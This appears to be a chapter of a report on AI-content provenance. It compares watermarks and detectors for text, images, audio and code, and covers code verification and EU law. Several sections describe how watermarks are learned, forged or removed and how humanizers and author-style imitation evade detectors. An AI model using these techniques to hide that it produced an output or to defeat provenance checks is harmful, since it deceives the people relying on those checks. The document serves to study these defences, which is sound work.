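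### The room in a picture or a recording

A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image contains more than three million colour values, and software can shift many of them by one shade in 256 without anyone noticing. One second of CD-quality sound contains 44,100 measurements per channel. A 200-token text has at most 200 places for a mark, and replacing even one word, such as "safe", changes what the reader sees.

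*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026) explains that pictures, sound and video have enough entropy to hold longer hidden messages, while current text watermarks can hold only a few bits. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) describes one audio watermark with a 32-bit message and another with 128 bits. Thirty-two bits can distinguish more than four billion messages, enough to identify a provider and a model. The software also repeats the message throughout the recording, so the mark can survive if part of the recording is lost.

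Both audio methods and many image methods work on finished files, so a company can mark the output of a system it didn't build. The extra room for hiding a mark is limited, however. Fritz notes that one leading video watermark can leave visible flaws in flat areas of the picture, where there is little detail to hide it. Serra and colleagues report that even the better audio marks slightly degrade the sound.

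### How the marks did in tests

Puccetti tested six text watermarks on two open models, setting the false-positive rate at 1%. Detectors caught 96% to 100% of watermarked 200-token texts and 83% to 96% of 50-token texts. After software replaced half the words with synonyms, they caught 48% to 99.5%, depending partly on the watermark's design.

| Text watermark | 200 tokens, unedited | 50 tokens, unedited | Half the words replaced |
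|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists that depend on earlier words | 100% | 92–96% | 76–86% |
| One green list for the whole text | 99–100% | 86–93% | 90–99.5% |
| Lists based on meaning, designed to survive translation | 96% | 84–85% | 48–56% |

The method designed to survive translation did worst when words were replaced with synonyms, so a watermark that passes one test may fail another. Puccetti presents the figures as illustrations, not a full evaluation. They probably overstate how well text watermarks work, because the models were small and the test texts were general web writing, which leaves plenty of choice in wording. OpenAI's detector, which is meant for real use, does worse. Rijo reports that its detection rate at 200 tokens drops from 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words change.

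Audio watermarks do better against routine changes. Serra and colleagues report that both methods they examined detect nearly all unmodified recordings. In one set of tests, common modifications raised the share of misread bits in the older, 128-bit method from about 3% to about 14%. A newer method misread only 0.5% under similar conditions.

An error rate of 14% leaves about 110 of the 128 bits correct. If the checker knows which message to expect, and each bit from an unmarked recording has a 50% chance of matching it, about 64 bits would match by chance. That gives a z-score of about 8, nearly twice that of the untouched 200-token text in the worked example. The comparison is rough, since none of these studies tests text and sound side by side, but it shows how many errors a longer message can contain and still be detected.

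### Surviving edits and resisting forgery

Providers want a watermark to survive minor edits, such as fixing a typo or shortening a paragraph, but such a watermark will also survive edits that make the text harmful. Suppose a company's chatbot writes a 200-token leaflet that calls a medicine safe during pregnancy, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". If each token's colour depends on the four tokens before it, the edit affects at most five tokens, and the z-score drops from 4.2 to about 4.1. The detector still attributes the leaflet to the company, although the chatbot never wrote that the medicine was unsafe.

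This counts as forgery even though the company's system wrote almost every word. Puccetti concludes that robustness trades off against resistance to forgery in every method the study covers. A digital signature is one extreme, since any edit invalidates it but nobody can forge it without the private key. The other is a watermark that tolerates so much editing that it stays in a text after the meaning has changed.

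The number of earlier tokens that determine each green list is part of the same trade-off. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend four, according to Puccetti. If an editor then changes one token in ten at random, only about 59% of tokens are unchanged and still follow the same four tokens, and the 200-token z-score falls from 4.2 to about 2.5. With one fixed list, 90% of the tokens would still count and the score would be about 3.8. But a fixed list makes the model favour the same tokens everywhere, which makes the list easier for an outsider to work out.

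Outsiders can sometimes learn a watermark without the key. Puccetti cites work by Jovanović and colleagues (2024), who learned enough about the watermarks they tested to forge them in new text and remove them more effectively. If someone forges a provider's watermark in libelous text, the provider could have to answer for text its model didn't generate.

Combining a signature with a watermark helps only in part. While the signature is intact, the checker can trust the exact wording. But an altered text can lose its signature and keep its watermark, and then the checker has only the watermark to rely on. Fritz suggests using a strict watermark for secure verification together with a more tolerant one for general detection. Both should fit more easily in a picture, which has more room than text. For text, researchers have proposed two-level schemes with the same aim, as well as watermarks that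 anyone can check without gaining the ability to forge them. Puccetti finds these publicly checkable watermarks less robust than those with a secret key.

### Why no mark is permanent

Better engineering can improve these trade-offs, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), Zhang and colleagues define a strong watermark as one that an attacker cannot remove without making the output noticeably worse. They prove that no such watermark is possible if two assumptions hold:

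1. The attacker can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original.
2. The attacker has some means of changing the output that preserves its quality often enough, and that can eventually lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of which watermarking method the provider used. A watermark is useful only if its detector rarely flags unmarked text, so only a small share of all the good answers to a question can count as marked. An attacker who can move freely among good answers will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked one.

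The theorem still applies to high-entropy text. A question with thousands of good answers leaves plenty of room for a watermark, but it also gives an attacker thousands of acceptable rewrites to choose from. The attacker has less freedom when there are only a few good answers, but the watermark is already weak in those cases.

Puccetti gives the theorem limited weight because Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tested the attack systematically and found that watermarks could resist it in practice. Their result is compatible with the proof and suggests that the tools they tried didn't meet its two assumptions. AI models have since become better at judging and rewriting text, so a 2025 test is weak evidence that watermarks would hold up against a capable attacker today.

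The theorem also covers images, because neither of its assumptions is specific to words. Fritz considers formal guarantees for image and video marks unlikely and expects a continuing arms race. Removal tests support this view. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) cites attacks that pushed detection below 50% for three leading families of image watermark. Serra and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which all available audio methods shared a weakness that can make the mark undetectable while the recording still sounds intact.

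Watermarks in pictures and sound therefore have a clear advantage over those in text when people merely compress, resize or repost the material, but a much smaller one when somebody tries to remove the mark. A newspaper checking a viral photo will often be dealing with ordinary reposting, while a fraud investigator should expect deliberate removal, whether the evidence is a picture or an e-mail.

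## Detectors that work without a mark

A detector is the only way to check the origin of a text that nobody has marked or logged. Such text can come from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. Puccetti points out that individuals can also fine-tune these models (train them further on a small amount of data), so a detector may be used on text from a model that nobody else has.

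### Guessing from the wording

The simplest text detectors measure how predictable a passage is. They run it through a language model and average the log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains that a high average suggests AI rather than human writing. "The room was clean and the staff were friendly" would probably score higher than "the lift smelled of oranges". Some people also write plain, conventional sentences, so these detectors can mistake their writing for AI text.

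Many commercial detectors are classifiers, usually neural networks trained on human and AI texts to tell them apart. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is trained on human texts and AI texts that closely match them, so the network should learn differences in style rather than subject matter. But the AI examples come from existing models, so the detector may miss text from a new model that writes differently.

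Both kinds of detector produce a score, and whoever runs the detector picks the threshold above which a text counts as AI-made. With a higher threshold, fewer human texts are wrongly flagged, but more AI texts are missed. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

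### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI writing. Take any set of possible texts, and compare the probability that a person writes something in that set with the probability that the model does. TV is the largest gap that any set can give. It is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text. The limit is:

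AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. That curve can't rise above 1 or above the false-positive rate plus TV, so the AUROC can't exceed the value the formula gives.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

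Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV shrinks as models improve; their theorem doesn't show that it is small. In support, they estimated the distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that larger versions came closer. The estimate was crude. Nobody can compute the true distance for real text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of sequences of words. Also, GPT-2 only continues text in the manner of the web, while companies train chatbots further to be helpful, which may well move their prose away from most people's.

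Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but object that a checker often has more than one sample. Suppose people use a certain stock phrase in 40% of their posts, a model uses it in 60%, and the posts differ in no other way. For a single post, TV is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.68. For five posts from the same account, TV rises to about 0.37 and the ceiling to 0.80. For 25 posts, the ceiling is about 0.95.

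Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, unless human and machine text have identical distributions, the total variation distance (TV) between them approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate. The number of samples needed can grow with the inverse square of the single-sample TV, so halving that TV can quadruple the number needed. This result helps a platform investigating a suspected bot, which may have posted hundreds of times. It does little for a teacher with one essay, although a longer essay also gives a detector more evidence. The result also assumes that all the samples come from one source, which is false if the account's owner writes half the posts.

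### Early detectors

The first results were poor. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, warning that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

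Early detectors could also be unfair to some groups. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports a finding that detection software labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English students as AI-generated. A plausible reason is that people writing in a second language rely on common words and phrases, and detectors that score predictability are more likely to flag such text.

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran 12 detectors on text from 11 models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, though ZeroGPT flagged at least 16.9% at any threshold. The detectors caught between 35% and 85% of AI text on average when nobody had altered it to avoid detection. A setting that discourages a model from repeating words cut detection by up to 38 percentage points.

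*RAID* also found that most detectors did better on the chat version of Mistral's model than on the base version, which had not been trained as an assistant. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 96% of the chat version's texts but only 29% of the base version's. Training a model to be a good assistant seems to give it a recognisable style, so better models may not always be harder to detect.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

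Commercial detectors have since become much more accurate on text that nobody has tried to disguise. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3% to 2.9%. An open-source detector built for GPT-2 flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold, so a school that picks a free tool could wrongly flag most of its students' own writing.

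Pangram also made few errors on passages under 50 words, apart from missing some news items. A detector can therefore offer evidence about many reviews and posts that are too short for the EU's marking rules.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models wrote from a simple prompt.

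Institutions can lose this accuracy through how they interpret the results. Pangram and GPTZero also return a "mixed" verdict for text that seems partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely gave an outright "AI" verdict to essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI use, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose by an order of magnitude.

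General-purpose AI models can now do the same job without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and asked whether a person or an AI wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. Many of the test texts were already public, so the models may have seen them in training, but accuracy on stories from after the training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower.

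These results also put a lower bound on TV, because the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones therefore shows that TV is at least about 0.97 for that kind of material. The lower bound from OpenAI's 2023 classifier was only 0.17. The theorem still holds, but the pessimistic assumption about TV has so far been wrong for ordinary chatbot prose.

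These results don't show whether detectors are still biased against non-native writers. A false-positive rate near zero limits how much bias there can be among the writers tested, but Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-positive figures and did not report results for non-native writers of English separately.

### Rewriting, imitation and new models

Detection gets much harder when a writer tries to avoid it. Programs called humanizers rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested one, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested another, Undetectable AI, on research abstracts and found that Pangram and GPTZero both missed more than 96% of the rewritten AI texts (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*,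 2026).

The two studies used different humanizers and different kinds of writing, so it isn't clear which explains their different results. A detector that resists one humanizer may still fail against another. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and an abstract that lost it would be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

Evasion doesn't require special software either. Epoch AI showed models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. Sadasivan and colleagues had described this case, noting that a model could narrow the distance between its text and human text by mimicking a particular person or group.

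Detectors trained on a company's earlier models can miss most of the text from its next one. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce 4,000 old abstracts to their key points and then rewrite them from those points. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In most tests the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Meta's open-weight Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had shifted most from their predecessors'.

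Adding detectors for more models also led to more false flags on human text. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and counted a flag from any of them. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram's results in these tests depend heavily on the material. The tests used different versions of the detector, and Pangram has retired the one that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

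| Test of Pangram | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: AI counterparts to human passages | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Epoch AI: simple prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI: imitation of an author's style | 0% | 10% |
| Karr and colleagues: AI abstracts for papers from 2013–15 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Karr and colleagues: AI versions of 2013–15 abstracts after Undetectable AI | 0% | 98.5% |
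| Nakajima and Mizuno: abstracts rewritten by 23 models | 0.02% | 6.5–79.8% |
| Desai and colleagues: fully AI-generated texts | 0% | 3% |

The false positive rate stays near zero throughout, while the miss rate ranges from zero to nearly 100%. A flag from a good detector is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of a flag.

Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. These flags are correct as evidence that AI touched the wording, but misleading if they are used to judge whether the author did the research. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay may be more likely to be punished than one who has AI write it and then runs it through a humanizer.

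Desai and colleagues asked models to judge a text's ideas and its prose separately. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as human in 99% of the texts where AI had written or edited a person's work. If that holds up in real classrooms, separate judgments would be more useful to a teacher than a single score. The same ability let Fable 5.2 identify who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference. An editor who asks a chatbot whether an anonymous review is AI-written could therefore also find out who wrote it.

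### Pictures, sound and video

Detectors for other media look for different traces, such as faint patterns in a picture's fine detail or a mismatch between lips and speech. Many do extremely well on academic test sets but less well on real material.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, all flagged by people as possible fakes in 2024. The AUROC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test sets. None scored above 0.58, which is close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of the accuracy the researchers expected from trained human analysts.

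These were hard cases, since people tended to submit material they couldn't judge themselves. The researchers also used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio, which could inflate those detectors' scores. The audio results are two years old, and voice generators and detectors have both changed since.

On images from the same collection, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.915 for its own system, up from 0.90 for the best commercial detector in the original test. At its default threshold, the system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake images) was 87%.

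Video detectors still have trouble with material they weren't built for. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors, and some scored above 0.90 on certain data sets. But detectors designed for faces did much worse on general scenes, and those that did well on general scenes scored only about 0.50 on faces.

AI-generated images are hard to detect partly because ordinary handling, such as compression or taking a screenshot, alters them. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five image detectors and misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 false positives. The misclassified images were significantly more compressed than the rest, and three of the five detectors rely on fine detail, which compression removes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that many standard tests use files straight from the generator, so their results may not reflect how well detectors work on compressed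 images or screenshots.

### Whether text is still the hardest

The best text detectors now make fewer errors on long, undisguised passages than image detectors make on pictures from social media. These recent results don't support the argument's second premise, that text is harder to verify than pictures, sound and video, though the premise holds for watermarks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to image detectors, because *Deepfake-Eval-2024* consists of material that had already puzzled people, while the text tests mostly use passages that researchers collected or generated themselves. A fair test would need e-mails and posts that readers had flagged as suspicious, with reliable evidence of who wrote them. That evidence is hard to get because a suspicious e-mail, unlike many suspicious pictures, usually has no original to compare it with.

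Still, ordinary sharing does less damage to the evidence in text than in pictures. Copying an essay into an e-mail leaves every word in place, while sending a photograph through a messaging app often compresses it and can destroy the traces a detector needs. But text is easy to rewrite on purpose, and a humanizer can do it in seconds.

Whether text is the hardest to detect depends on the method and on who is trying to hide what. The claim that it is the hardest looked more plausible in early 2023, when OpenAI's detector missed three-quarters of the AI passages in its test. If the user is careless, text may now be the easiest of the four to detect. A determined user can defeat text detectors, and probably detectors for the other three.

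### What a flag is worth

How far to trust a flag depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, b, which is the share of AI-made items among everything tested. If TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged item is AI-made is:

TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

If AI wrote a tenth of the essays in a course, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would be right in 91% of its flags. If AI wrote one in a thousand posts on a forum, only about 8% of the same detector's flags would be right, because out of 100,000 posts it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999.

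Image detectors would do even worse on such a forum. The combined detector in *Fusion Under Component Failure* flagged 66 real pictures in a set of 2,000, so its false-positive rate was at least 3.3%. If one picture in a thousand were AI-made, fewer than 3% of the pictures it flagged would be fakes, even if it caught every fake.

The best text detectors have changed this calculation. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a false-positive rate of 0.02% for Pangram. With a true-positive rate of 90%, about 82% of flags on the forum would be right. But the measurement rests on one false flag among 5,000 abstracts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Across that interval, the share of flags that would be right falls from more than 99% to 45%. If a platform tested 100,000 human posts and found 20 false flags, the measured rate would be the same, but the range for the share of correct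 flags would narrow to between about 74% and 88%.

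## Computer code

A bank can test a function for calculating loan repayments by running it on loans whose correct repayments it already knows. This test works the same way whether a programmer or an AI model wrote the function. Finding out which of them wrote it is much harder. There are only a few sensible ways to write such a function, so a person and a model may well produce the same one.

### Watermarks that can break a program

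A watermark that pushes a model towards a slightly worse word does little harm in an essay, but in a program it can cause an error. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, give an example from a standard set of programming problems. The correct word after "return" was "sum", but "sum" happened to be on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the watermark pushed the model to write "mean" and the program failed.

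Lee and colleagues designed a watermark called SWEET that leaves predictable tokens unmarked. The software favours green tokens only where the entropy of the model's choice is above a threshold. The checker also skips low-entropy tokens, so they don't dilute the count. Besides the key, the checker therefore needs a language model to estimate the entropy at each position, but this model can be smaller than the one that wrote the code.

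The researchers tested SWEET on StarCoder, an open model for writing code, with three sets of Python problems. The table shows how often the model's first answer worked when each watermark was strong enough to reach an AUROC of at least 0.9.

| Problem set | No watermark | SWEET | Ordinary green lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 32.6% | 25.3% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 33.2% | 24.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 18.8% | 8.6% |

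SWEET reduced the number of working programs by 2% to 29%, while ordinary green lists reduced it by 24% to 67%. At a false-positive rate below 5%, SWEET's detector caught 55% to 84% of the marked programs. StarCoder is weak by today's standards. A stronger model would solve more of the problems, but it would probably concentrate more probability on a single token at each step, which would leave less room for a mark.

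Keyed randomness, the approach behind Claude's watermark, has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues tested one such method and found that about as many programs worked with the watermark as without it, but detection was close to guessing, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.55. Making the model's choices more random raised the AUROC to about 0.74, but the model made more mistakes, and the share of working programs fell by 40% or more.

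These programs were short (the human solutions to the problems average 57 tokens). A file with thousands of lines could hold a detectable mark even if only a small share of its tokens could have been chosen differently.

Anthropic says Claude's watermark can still act on arbitrary choices in code, such as the wording of comments. But comments are the easiest part of a program to remove, because deleting them doesn't affect what the program does. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a machine, discards them anyway, so the app that a customer downloads may have lost the mark even if nobody tried to remove it.

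Deliberate removal is also easier in code than in prose, because checking whether an altered version is as good as the original takes less judgement. A programmer can rename the variables, reorder lines that don't depend on each other, and then run the program's tests to see whether it still works.

### Detectors for code

Detectors that work without a watermark did badly in the same experiments. Lee and colleagues tested several built for prose, including GPTZero and an OpenAI classifier, and found AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.61. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) combined seven text detectors because a single detector used on code tended to be biased towards one verdict.

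Later researchers trained detectors on code itself. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a million samples in seven programming languages from 43 models. The samples included code that people and AI had written together, and code designed to evade detection. Existing detectors failed to generalise to languages and kinds of software outside their narrow training data.

*AICD Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to two million samples, 77 models and nine languages. According to the paper, the high scores in earlier work are a poor guide to real use, where a detector faces unfamiliar models and languages and people trying to fool it. For example, a detector trained on one company's Python could score well on similar code and still be useless to a firm that writes C with a newer model.

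Programmers also remove some of the evidence without meaning to. Many teams run an automatic formatter that gives everyone's code the same spacing and line breaks, which erases any such patterns in a model's formatting.

### Estimating how much code AI writes

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one file can still give a good estimate of how much of the code in millions of files is AI-written. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description.

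The version published in *Science*, Daniotti (2026), applies the classifier to five million functions on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 on functions outside its training data.

Daniotti and colleagues don't simply report the share of functions that the classifier flags. They correct it for the classifier's known error rates:

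AI share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 8%, and AI wrote 29,000 of 100,000 functions. The classifier flags 26,100 AI functions and 5,680 human ones, or 31.8% of the total. The formula corrects this to 29%, but it doesn't identify which of the flagged functions are human work, and about 18% of them are. Applied to a single function, the formula gives an AI share of 112% if the classifier flags it and −10% if it doesn't. Neither value is meaningful for one function, but the average over many functions is close to the true share.

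A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the assumed error rates are wrong. If the classifier catches only 70% of the functions that a newer model writes, and the researchers still assume 90%, the estimate in this example falls from 29% to 22%. The *Science* version reports somewhat lower accuracy on newer models, and better results after retraining. Programmers may also pick up habits from AI code, which would raise the false-positive rate.

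Reassuringly, the US estimate starts at about zero in 2020, as it should. But the figures cover only open-source Python and are two years old, so they are probably well below AI's share today.

### Labels that programmers leave

Programmers can also record AI's help themselves in commits, which are saved batches of changes with a date, an author and a short message. Some coding agents add a line to the message that names the AI as co-author, and Claude Code does so by default.

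*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used such traces to estimate that 16% to 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. That figure counts projects, so it doesn't show what share of AI-written code has a label. The share could be low, since users can turn the label off, and someone who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves no trace unless they mention it.

A commit label has much the same weaknesses as provenance metadata. It doesn't carry over when someone copies a function into another project, and because it lacks a signature, anyone can type one. But it takes almost no effort to add, doesn't affect the program and can name the exact model. For a company that wants to keep track of its own code and trusts its staff, it is a better tool than a watermark or a detector.

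### What tests, reviews and proofs can establish

Programmers usually check a program's behaviour with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing a test doesn't establish that the program works on untested inputs, and there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. For example, a function that compares two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, finds many crashes but still covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

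In a security review, people or software tools check the code for weaknesses, such as a web form that passes what a visitor types straight into a database command. A review can find problems that nobody thought to test for. If it finds nothing, the code may be safe or the review may have missed something.

Formal verification gives a stronger result. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would choose AI-written code with such a proof over handcrafted code.

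Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which the company produced with Theorem, a verification firm. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected results of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal properties, Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker verified them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years and patched some of the code.

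EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The work took a few weeks.

The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers, and it relies on a model of how Linux behaves. It covers only the parts of each library that the test programs reach, and doesn't rule out other kinds of bug. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program on Linux, which the two firms believe is the first of its kind.

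What the specification leaves out matters more. The contractor's script could be flawlessly proven never to crash and still copy customer records to an outside server every night. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specifications and assumptions. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but warns that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified".

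A more ambitious specification can cover security. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved that the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal has several security properties, including forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a proof checker verified them. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works, and if those are wrong, the proof may not apply to the real app.

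### How often AI-written code is flawed

Knowing whether AI wrote a piece of code would help predict the code's behaviour if AI-written code were much more dangerous than human code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, on 89 tasks in which it is easy to create a known security weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave 80 such tasks to more than 100 models, and 45% of the answers introduced a vulnerability.

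These numbers are worrying but hard to interpret, because both studies chose tasks with a trap in them and neither had people do the same tasks for comparison. Two experiments with human control groups had conflicting results. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) studied 47 people and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students wrote a program in C, and those with AI help produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

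The tasks may explain the difference, since the first experiment included encryption and database queries while the second involved a shopping list. Both used very old models, so their results are weak evidence of the size of any gap today.

Studying the safety of AI code in real software is harder, because researchers first have to find out which code AI wrote, and the detectors they depend on work badly for code. If a detector wrongly flags simple, repetitive human code as AI-written, and such code has fewer flaws than average, the study will make AI code look safer than it is.

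Human-written code also has many flaws. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to model and check CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. People wrote most of CPython long before AI coding tools existed. With 16% of the program done, the project had 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash the program or corrupt its memory. A firm that reviewed only code labeled as AI-written would miss all of these bugs.

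### The case for relying on product safety law

If the danger in code lies in what it does, the EU may be right to leave code out of its marking duty and regulate the code's safety instead. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law from 2024, does this for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with an initial warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, when the main duties start, they must also deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix new ones during a support period, and take care with the outside components they use.

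These duties apply regardless of who or what wrote the code. They protect users of a banking app much better than a watermark would, because the bank must fix a dangerous flaw whether a model or a programmer introduced it.

The objection is convincing for ordinary commercial software, but the Act has gaps. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, so the quality of the check depends heavily on the company. The Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody sells, although commercial products contain a great deal of it. It also largely exempts programs that a company writes only for its own use.

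Malicious code is a larger gap. A safety law for manufacturers does little to stop someone from building a fake bank login page, and the page has no flaw to fix because it works as its maker intended. Running suspicious code on an isolated machine can expose an attack, but some malware stays idle when it detects that it is being monitored. Requiring AI-generated code to be marked would help even less, since an attacker could remove the mark or use an open model that doesn't add one.

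The Act also doesn't help people who need to know who wrote a program. A teacher can't tell whether a student can program just by checking that the student's solution works. Companies may also need to know who wrote their code. If one version of a model turned out to generate predictable passwords, its customers would want to find every file it had written. They would need records such as commit labels to do that, because an estimate like that of Daniotti and colleagues could only suggest how much code was affected.

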